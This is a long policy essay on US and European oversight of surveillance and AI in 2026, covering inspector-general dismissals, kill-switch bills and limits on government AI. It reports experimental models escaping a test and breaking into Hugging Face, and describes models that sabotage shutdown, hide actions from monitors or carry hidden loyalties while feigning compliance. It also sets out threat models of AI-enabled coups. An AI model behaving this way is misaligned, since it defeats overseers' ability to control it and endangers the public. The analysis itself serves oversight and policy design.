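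The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from 3 January. Elections are supposed to check a president in this way, but the outgoing Congress can still pass laws until then. Jim Himes, who will chair the House intelligence committee, has promised aggressive oversight of the administration's spying, yet he urged Republicans to renew Section 702 before Democrats take over. He expects the new Congress to pass "a very different 702", which is why opponents want to wait. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, civil liberties groups argue that reform is more urgent because AI makes it cheaper to analyse Americans' data on a large scale.

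Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill to avoid a separate vote on warrants. But in early December that bill was in doubt because of divisions over the Iran war, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

### Dismissed watchdogs and the power of removal

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate. Congress created most of these posts from 1978 onwards, giving inspectors access to their agency's files and a duty to report to the agency head and Congress. They can find things that no outsider could, as the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general did with purchased location data. But they cannot order an agency to stop a practice, and the heads of some security departments may block an inquiry if they tell Congress why.

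Four days after returning to office in January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate anyone, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. Defenders say a president should be able to choose who works in his administration. In 1981, before Congress passed the notice rules, Ronald Reagan also dismissed all the inspectors general he had inherited, though he later rehired some of them.

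Whistleblowers depend heavily on these inspectors, because employees with secret information cannot legally take it to a newspaper. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump was pressing Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, judged the complaint credible and urgent, which gave the acting intelligence director seven days to send it to Congress. The director asked the Justice Department, which told him he did not have to. Congress learned of the complaint only because Atkinson wrote to the committees himself. The administration handed it over on 25 September, after a public outcry. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

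Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. That left one member, too few for a quorum, so the board could not open new investigations. Walton, the judge who had defended the FISA court's record in 2013, ruled that two of the removals were unlawful. An appeals court left those two removals in effect while the government appealed.

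The law has since moved further in the president's favour. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect the heads of some expert agencies from dismissal without good cause. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat on the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025 without claiming any misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Court sided with him in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and the chief justice wrote, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it" (quoted in Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

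One democratic argument for the ruling is that voters can punish a president for an agency's bad decision only if the president had the power to prevent it. Caputo thinks the Court is trying to make government easier to understand by making clear who is responsible, and he accepts that complexity has weakened accountability. But he thinks the Court is weakening expert agencies just when advanced AI requires more expertise.

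The argument from accountability is strongest for agencies that regulate companies, where the president's interests and the public's often coincide, and weak for bodies that investigate the president's own officials. Voters cannot hold anyone responsible for an abuse they never hear about, and watchdogs who expect to lose their jobs are less likely to report one. After *Slaughter*, Congress would find it much harder to protect the head of an AI safety agency from dismissal.

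### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration has chosen a voluntary approach to advanced AI. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

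Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Clayton. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also take part, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

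The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what role the government should play. It will also look at how companies report hacks and other incidents and how officials could respond better under existing law, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

The administration's main reason for this approach is competition with China. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said. Trump has long resisted heavy regulation for the same reason, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the Force's job is to coordinate agencies, not to act as a regulator. Coordination is valuable because AI affects defence, consumer protection and the civil service. A voluntary accord is also quick. Six rivals accepted common commitments in one day and can revise them as the technology changes, whereas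 a statute might take Congress years and be out of date by the time it passed.

The accord could make companies more careful if the auditors are independent and publish what they find. But it does not limit officials, and the president can dismiss everyone on the Force. The Force must also keep America ahead in a technology while judging how dangerous it is, a dual role that once compromised the Atomic Energy Commission. Clayton's position is especially awkward because the agencies he oversees are likely to be among the heaviest users of AI for surveillance, and he has been asking Congress to renew their powers.

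### National security exclusions in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but it exempts AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A police force that uses face recognition to find a burglar has to follow the Act, while an intelligence service that uses the same software only to watch suspected spies does not. If the service lends the software to the police for ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use.

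The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, which limited what its legislators could do. The danger is that each state also decides, in the first instance, what counts as national security. In 2021 reporters found that Hungarian journalists and lawyers had been targeted with Pegasus spyware, and a senior member of the governing party admitted that the interior ministry had bought it. Hungary's data protection authority concluded in January 2022 that the surveillance in the cases it had examined was lawful, largely on national security grounds.

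Governments that invoke national security do not always win in court. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that governments ordering phone companies to keep everyone's data cannot escape EU privacy law merely by invoking national security. They may order such retention for a limited time if they face a serious and genuine threat.

The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States all signed it. The convention excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. It creates no court to enforce that condition, which weakens it. However, people in the Council's member states can complain to the European Court of Human Rights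 under an older treaty. In 2021 that court ruled that Britain's bulk interception of messages had lacked adequate safeguards, nearly eight years after campaigners brought the case.

The strength of European oversight varies by country because so much is left to national law, and Germany has some of the strongest. In May 2020 its Constitutional Court ruled, in a case that foreign journalists helped to bring, that the constitution protects foreigners abroad from German surveillance. In the United States, by contrast, even the warrant requirement that reformers want for Section 702 would protect only Americans. The German court gave parliament until the end of 2021 to change the law, and parliament created an Independent Control Council, on which former senior judges and prosecutors review important surveillance measures, normally before they begin, and can stop them. But the council still meets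 in secret, and the same reform gave the foreign intelligence service explicit permission to hack foreign communications companies.

### Could AI help the overseers?

The technology that lets a ministry read everyone's messages could also let a legislature read the ministry's files. Suppose a committee obtains a million pages of 500 words each. One employee would need about 17 years to read them. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-5 mini in 2025, a model could read them for about $170. If it wrongly marked 1% of the pages as suspicious, staff could check those 10,000 pages in about 330 hours, at two minutes a page. These mistakes would do less harm than false alarms about citizens, which can lead to arrests.

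Caputo makes the fullest case for using AI in this way. Since the 1880s, he argues, governments have relied on experts to manage complex technology, and judges and legislators have struggled to follow what the experts do. They responded by demanding more procedures and records, until these became hard to understand too. The environmental regulator recently took three years to revise one limit on fine particles in the air, a process that involved 700,000 comments and a 200-page introduction. A judge reviewing such a decision often checks only that the paperwork exists, because checking the reasoning would take too long. AI could explain the technical parts and identify the assumptions the conclusion depends on.

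He also wants agencies to keep a file on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, test results and versions, so that a court could see what influenced a decision. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, where secrecy makes oversight hardest.

AI can only analyze the records a committee receives, so it would have been little help to the Congress that funded the Manhattan Project, and it cannot detect a search that an agency never logged. An agency could also use AI to overwhelm its critics with documents, or to write records that will pass review by the models its critics use. Caputo acknowledges that the tools would need testing for each field, and he considers it more speculative that AI could eventually verify whether an agency's decision was right.

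Congress would also need people who can tell when the model is wrong. Its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the work the Office of Technology Assessment used to do. To analyze classified records, the team would need a model running on secure computers, and the executive branch might be the largest customer of the company that supplied it.

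## Proposed limits on how officials use AI and on their power to stop it

Courts, committees and inspectors usually find out about an abuse after it has happened. Some proposals are meant to prevent abuse by limiting what a government's own AI systems will do or who can command them. Others would let officials block or shut down a company's model, which could prevent a disaster but would also give those officials a new power they could misuse.

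### Six limits on government AI

Forethought recommends versions of most of the limits below. Its main concern is AI-enabled coups, though several of the limits would also make everyday abuses harder.

| Limit | What it would block | Who enforces it | How a determined leader could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Coups and abuses that need AI to break the law | The developer, through training, and the agency that buys the system | Change the law, retrain the model or buy another |
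| Published rules of behaviour | Secret instructions to favour one person | Outside testers, who compare what the model does with the rules | Use a separate version with classified rules |
| Several suppliers for military systems | One company's hidden loyalty spreading through the whole force | The defence department and the committees that fund it | Exclude the suppliers that refuse orders |
| No single commander of enough force for a coup | A small group using robots in place of soldiers | Congress, by requiring a second person to confirm some orders | Put a loyalist in the second post or declare an emergency |
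| Usage records open to legislators | Secret searches and secret targeting | Committees whose staff have security clearance | Withhold the records or run a copy that keeps none |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Abuses that employees know about | Inspectors general and courts | Dismiss the inspectors or replace the employees with AI |

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these limits on the way to seizing power, but thinks they would still help, because some leaders might consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. It also says that a leader cannot remove certain limits alone, such as terms of service that a company has built into its software. That is true of one company's terms, but the leader could switch to another supplier, as Hegseth told Anthropic he could. Most of the limits would delay a leader, who would have to retrain the army's robots or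 replace the second commander to remove them. Engineers, officers and legislators might notice these changes.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents for government and other high-stakes work to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would be loyal to the official it works for but refuse to break the law for them. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models can read a statute and reason about how it applies, so programmers no longer need to translate each law into code, as earlier scholars mostly assumed they would. O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties on the agents themselves, which they say need not involve giving the agents rights.

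American tax law shows how this could work. It is a crime for the president, the vice president, their staff or most cabinet members to ask the Internal Revenue Service to audit a particular taxpayer, and an IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general. A law-following AI agent would refuse a president's order to audit a particular opposition donor, and Congress could give the agent the same duty to report.

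But an AI agent might find nothing illegal in a White House request to audit everyone who claimed a deduction common among opposition donors. An official could also divide an unlawful job among several agents, so that one lists the donors, another picks the tax returns and a third writes the letters, and none has enough information to object.

A leader with enough votes can also change the law. Viktor Orbán's party had the majority it needed to rewrite Hungary's constitution, and law-following AI would have helped carry out the new one. Forethought proposes a further rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests. This would cover some cases that a requirement to follow the law misses, but it is harder to apply because almost anything an elected government does successfully helps its party.

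### Who decides what is lawful?

An official whose AI system refuses an order can insist that the order is lawful, and may have a lawyer's opinion to support this. In August 2002, the US Justice Department advised the CIA that waterboarding a prisoner would not break the law against torture. The department withdrew its main memorandum on the subject less than two years later. An AI system trained to accept the executive's legal advice would have gone along with the waterboarding. But training the system to ignore that advice would mean letting it overrule the government's lawyers.

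Soldiers also have to judge which orders to refuse, and courts have mostly required them to disobey only when an order is clearly illegal. In October 1956 Israeli border police shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim for breaking a curfew they did not know about. The court that tried the policemen held that a soldier must refuse an order when its illegality is as plain as a black flag flying over it. An AI system could likewise refuse plainly illegal orders, such as firing on a peaceful crowd, and send doubtful ones to a lawyer who doesn't work for the official who gave them.

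The lawyers' caseload need not be large. Suppose an AI system receives a million orders a year, 100 of them unlawful. If it refuses 99% of the unlawful orders and 0.1% of the lawful ones, it refuses 99 unlawful orders and about 1,000 lawful ones, so about 91% of its refusals are mistakes. Agency heads would soon demand a more obedient system. But about 1,100 refusals a year is only four or five each working day, and a small legal office could correct most of the mistakes quickly.

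Refusals also give power to the company that trains the system. Congress could take back much of that power by writing the rules for government models itself and making suppliers disclose any other grounds for refusal. It would not be enough for companies to publish their general rules, because agencies often use a different version of the model, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

Congress would also have to protect lawful refusals, because under the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713, the Pentagon could exclude a law-following model as a supply chain risk for its refusals.

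If Congress does nothing, either the company or the executive will decide which orders government AI refuses. A company's mistake is usually easier to correct than the executive's, because officials can buy from a competitor but citizens can't choose another government. This is a reason to let companies keep some limits for now, but a weaker one if one company supplies most of the government's AI.

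### Audits and several suppliers

A system with a hidden loyalty might pretend to follow all of these rules. Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine each model, its training data and the code used to train it. If each audit had a 60% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, the chance that three independent audits would all miss it is 0.4³, or 6.4%.

Auditors who share methods do much worse. Suppose no current method can detect 30% of hidden loyalties, and each auditor has an independent 86% chance of finding any of the others. Each audit still succeeds about 60% of the time, but three together miss about 30% of hidden loyalties, and ten more auditors would hardly help. It would be better if auditors used different methods, for instance with one studying the model's internal workings, another its training data and another its behaviour in a staged crisis.

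Audits also raise false alarms. If each audit wrongly flags 5% of honest systems, three independent audits will flag about 14% of honest systems at least once. A leader in a hurry could cite those false alarms to dismiss a real warning.

Forethought's advice to buy military AI from several companies can backfire. If each of three suppliers has an independent 2% chance of hiding a loyalty in its systems, the chance that at least one does so is almost 6%, while the chance that two or more do is only about 0.1%. Using several suppliers therefore helps if plotters need most of the force. But it could hurt if a small part is enough while the rest does nothing, which Davidson considers plausible. To get the benefit, an army would have to instruct each company's systems to resist an attack on the government by another's. Those instructions could start a battle by mistake, so people would need a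 reliable way to stop one.

### Commanders, records and whistleblowers

Forethought's rule that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup is hard to reconcile with the US Constitution, which makes the president commander-in-chief of all the armed forces. Congress might have more success with a narrower rule requiring a second person to confirm any order for robots inside the country to use force against civilians.

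Choosing that person is difficult, but a federal judge would be better than the governor of the state concerned. Judges already approve search warrants at short notice, and a president can't dismiss them. A governor could also act as a check on the president, but a governor's veto could have stopped Dwight Eisenhower from using soldiers in Little Rock in 1957 to protect nine Black students whom the state's governor had kept out of a school.

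A usage log would show legislators which orders officials gave. For each order, the system would write an entry and calculate a short digital fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry would therefore change every later fingerprint. If the agency sent its latest fingerprint to Congress each day, committee staff could check whether anyone had rewritten the log.

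Committee staff could not tell whether officials had used another copy of the AI system that kept no log, just as auditors cannot review database searches that the FBI never recorded. Forethought wants AI developers to share information about how they use their computing power. If agencies did the same, staff could look for computing time missing from the logs.

Whistleblowers can reveal abuses missing from the logs, but only if people still work where the abuses happen. An automated tax office might have no one who could notice that it was choosing whom to audit by political party. Each sensitive office could keep some trained employees with a right to inspect the system's work, though this would reduce the savings from automation. The law would also have to let these employees report to someone outside the executive, because presidents have dismissed inspectors general.

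### Safeguards for a single national project

A single national project would leave the government without a second supplier. Forethought advises governments not to centralise AI development unless necessary to reduce other risks. For *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) interviewed experts about how to make such a project safer, but took no position on whether the United States should have one.

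She wants technical teams to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model shows certain dangerous abilities, and whenever "effective compute" grows by a set amount. Effective compute combines the computing used in training with improvements in method. When she wrote, OpenAI's own rules required new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold.

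For emergencies, she suggests a channel like CRITIC, which American agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. The project would have to show at fixed checkpoints that it was safe to continue. An engineer could take a safety concern to a body required to resolve it, and could stay anonymous by having someone else present the case. The project's internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team would check its work. A board of technical experts would sit above them all, with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject decisions such as training a new model or giving AI systems wider permissions.

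Most of these safeguards would work better against accidents than against coups, although Hastings-Woodhouse includes internal power grabs among the crises the project should prepare for. The reports on dangerous abilities would go to the board and to nominated officials in the executive, so a president who meant to misuse the project would be among the first to learn what it could do.

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the board as well. Congress can't prevent this by reserving the power to remove members for itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that officials whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law. Congress could instead fund the project one training run at a time, and only after the board had reported to the relevant committees. A president who dismissed the board would then have to ask for the next run's funding without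 its report.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Officials also need a way to deal with dangerous models in private hands. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a House bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

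The Homeland Security secretary could order a company to act after a "covered incident", according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Such incidents would include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors or gaining access to its own weights, as well as unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first have the company restrict access or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself. Officials would have no direct access to its servers but could inspect them afterwards.

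The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, that the company offers to outside users, and that earn it at least $500 million a year. It might therefore not cover unreleased models, including the kind that attacked Hugging Face, and it would not cover a model that a government built for its own use. The cost threshold will also cover less over time. If better methods cut costs threefold each year, the slowest rate in the estimates Barnett cites, a model that takes $300 million of computing to develop today would drop below the threshold in about a year.

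A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, or about $178 million a day, so the maximum fine would take about 11% of its daily revenue. That is a large share, but a company might pay it for a while to keep a valuable product running. Thierer, quoted by Reason, doubts that the government could use the bill to stop a cyberattack in time and fears that companies would do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety.

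### The Senate talks and a new agency

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a broader bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would give AI companies a "duty of care", according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story published by Ya Libnan. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill within about a week, but in early December Congress still had no clear consensus on what to pass.

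A June House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan relies on audits instead. It would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, and a company that failed to comply could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

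Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, wants a cabinet-level, independent AI safety agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases, and order a pause or a shutdown. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes the proposal from his campaign plan. A cabinet-level agency would be hard to make independent, since cabinet members work for the president.

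### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants officials to be able to intervene earlier. In June, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company asked Congress to create legal authority to block dangerous deployments, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. On 30 November, Amodei published "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

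The head of Anthropic proposes that companies assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would have much the same access as employees. Officials could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits and safety had not kept pace, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

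The newest idea is a "speed limit" on AI that helps to build its own successors. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model for that work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety research. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law, so Anthropic's experience will provide little evidence of the full wait's drawbacks.

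Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a little unfair, because Amodei would subject the blocking power to a defined administrative process, as Hot Air's otherwise hostile column *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) acknowledges. But Le Pogam is right that the risk lies with the officials, because how well the process restrains them depends almost entirely on what it requires.

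Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects a ban or a pause partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

### Testing each power to block

Any power to stop a model should pass the same six tests. Officials should state their grounds in writing and support them with evidence. The order should expire unless they renew it, and the company should be able to appeal to someone other than the official who issued it. The person who decides should be hard to fire for an unwelcome decision, and officials should tell Congress about the order promptly. The Commerce Department's June directive against Anthropic did badly on nearly all of these tests.

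| Power | Grounds and evidence | Limit on time or scope | Who decides | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce directive, June 2026 | A private letter with unpublished reasons | None fixed; lasted 18 days | Commerce secretary | Lawsuits on narrow grounds |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed type of incident | Proportionate to the danger | Homeland Security secretary | A request to the secretary |
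| Senate negotiations | "Reasonable" precautions, checked by government auditors | Undecided in September | Commerce secretary, with a possible role for courts | Federal court |
| El-Sayed's agency | None in the campaign's summary | None in the campaign's summary | A new cabinet-level agency | None in the campaign's summary |
| Amodei's outline | Risk assessments and mandatory tests | A 60- to 90-day wait before a model helps build others, which an agency could extend | Government, advised by independent evaluators | To be defined in the administrative process |

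The Kill Switch Act has the clearest grounds, because an investigator can check whether a model resisted a shutdown or ten people died. Its weak point is independence, since the secretary who issues the order also hears the company's request and can be dismissed by the president. General administrative law would normally let the company sue as well, but a court could take weeks to rule.

The Senate approach handles appeals better but defines the grounds less clearly, since "reasonable" could mean almost anything until courts define it. El-Sayed's summary is a campaign promise and would need much more detail to pass any of the tests.

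Congress could improve all four proposals by adding the same few clauses. One could end an order after 30 days unless a judge extended it, and another could require the secretary to send the order and the evidence to the relevant committees within two days. The Obernolte–Trahan draft has another useful clause, which would end its audit rules after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Officials can already sanction an AI company without a specific statute, fixed thresholds or published reasons, as Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* points out. Emil Michael has said the government will probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Opponents of these bills often compare them with a government that cannot stop a model, which is no longer true of the current one. A narrow statute with a right of appeal could leave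 companies better protected than they are now, if it replaced the informal methods.

A new law might only add to officials' existing powers. To prevent this, Congress could make the law the only way they can legally block a model. It did something similar in 1978, when it made FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the exclusive means of electronic surveillance inside the country. President Bush bypassed that rule after 2001, but his critics could cite it as a clear standard when they called his surveillance programme illegal.

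### Would approval powers become censorship?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI until the spring of 2026, now co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology. He expects Democrats to create a federal AI department that would have to approve every frontier model. He predicts that regulators would withhold approval until companies addressed their concerns about misinformation and dissenting views. He told the *All-In* podcast in November that the result would be a surveillance and censorship state "turbocharged by superintelligence". He compares this with the pandemic, when officials pressed social media companies to remove posts.

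Officials did press social media companies to remove posts. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to this pressure without deciding whether it was lawful, because the plaintiffs could not show a close enough link between the pressure and the harm they claimed. A power to approve AI models would give officials more leverage than informal pressure on a company like Facebook. People increasingly get their information from a few AI models, and one change to a model affects millions of answers.

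The danger comes from more than one party. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". The Cato Institute reports that the Federal Trade Commission intends to pursue AI companies if it considers ideological bias in their models a deceptive practice. Sacks himself defended the June directive, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models even though no law required models to be approved.

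The risk of censorship depends mostly on what a statute lets officials object to. A regulator who may act only on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control has little excuse to ask about a model's politics. The broad duty of care discussed in the Senate talks would leave more room for abuse. A hostile secretary could call it unreasonable to release a model that repeats false claims about vaccines, or one that criticises the president.

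Maryland once required cinemas to submit films to a state board for approval. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that such a censor could hold a film back only briefly before going to court, where it had to prove that the film was unlawful and the judge had to decide promptly. Congress could apply the same rules to AI by letting an agency delay a model for a few weeks, after which the agency would have to persuade a judge to block it. These cases would be harder to judge than film cases because much of the evidence would be technical and some of it secret.

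### Would the rules protect large companies?

Sacks also accuses Anthropic of trying to capture its regulator. In August, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called its ideas a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts that models would have to wait for tests while China moved ahead. Kahn replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

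Models will queue for testing if the agency has too few testers when companies release several at once. According to Amar Ujala, four companies released 12 models in the six weeks to 18 November. If each model needed one team for three weeks, three teams could have tested only six models in that time, while six teams could have tested all 12. The salaries of a few more teams would be far less than the revenue companies lose by waiting.

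The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan under which the government must evaluate each model but cannot block it, and a developer may release the model if the evaluators miss their deadline. If the agency had too few staff to meet its deadlines, developers could release models without a completed evaluation, whereas in Sacks's scenario understaffing would stop all releases.

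The size thresholds weaken the argument that the rules would crush start-ups. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June framework covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, and only their models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A start-up could grow for years before the rules applied. But it might struggle to attract investors if it expected heavy costs once it reached the threshold, and by then incumbents with many lawyers would have influenced the rules' details.

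The evaluators' independence is a more serious concern. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes a September post in which Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Hot Air extends the accusation to the whole field of AI safety. A shared background doesn't prove an evaluator is biased, and few people outside the field have the skills to do this work. Still, Anthropic was able to remove much of the strongest evidence from METR's public report in October. A public agency could reduce the problem by choosing and paying the evaluators itself, and by barring them from working for a company for some years after they test its models.

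In the same post, Sacks told Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to slow down voluntarily if they were worried, because the two of them were the frontier. Anthropic has slowed a little, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that slows alone cannot make its rivals do the same, which is the usual reason for a law. A waiting period would also set back the leading company most, so it is an odd choice for a firm that only wanted to stay ahead.

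### Inspectors from other countries

A domestic regulator cannot check what China is training, and may not want to tell the public what its own government is training. International inspectors could do both, and no president could dismiss them. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national AI project to develop ways of verifying an international agreement, including controls built into AI chips. These controls could confirm that nobody was carrying out a forbidden training run, and could do so without revealing the model being trained. They might also let whoever held the keys to them slow or disable other people's chips, so governments would need to share the keys. Inspection can also miss what a state hides. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors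 were visiting its declared sites, and they uncovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991.

### What the new Congress could do

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027. Trahan is pushing for independent experts to test leading models, and Lieu has promised hearings. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report published by CityNews, cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Some Republicans also want limits.

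President Trump can veto any bill, and said in September that existing powers were enough. He has also tried to stop states from regulating AI, so one possible bargain is to override some state rules in return for federal ones, as both the Obernolte–Trahan draft and proposals in the Senate talks would do. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes broad pre-emption of state laws and sees his principles as a minimum. Lawmakers have not agreed on pre-emption.

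Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature, so the new majority may start by uncovering information. The committees could ask for the reasoning behind the June directive, or for a list of orders that Pentagon AI systems have refused.

The leading proposals in the Associated Press report cover safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reports, transparency and kill switches, all aimed at companies and their models. Limits on the government's own AI have attracted much less attention in Congress, although Congress could attach such limits to money the Pentagon needs. A defence bill could require a second supplier for any system able to use force, and require the system's usage records to go to the armed services committees. Trump could veto that bill too, but he would also be rejecting the rest of the defence budget's authorisation.
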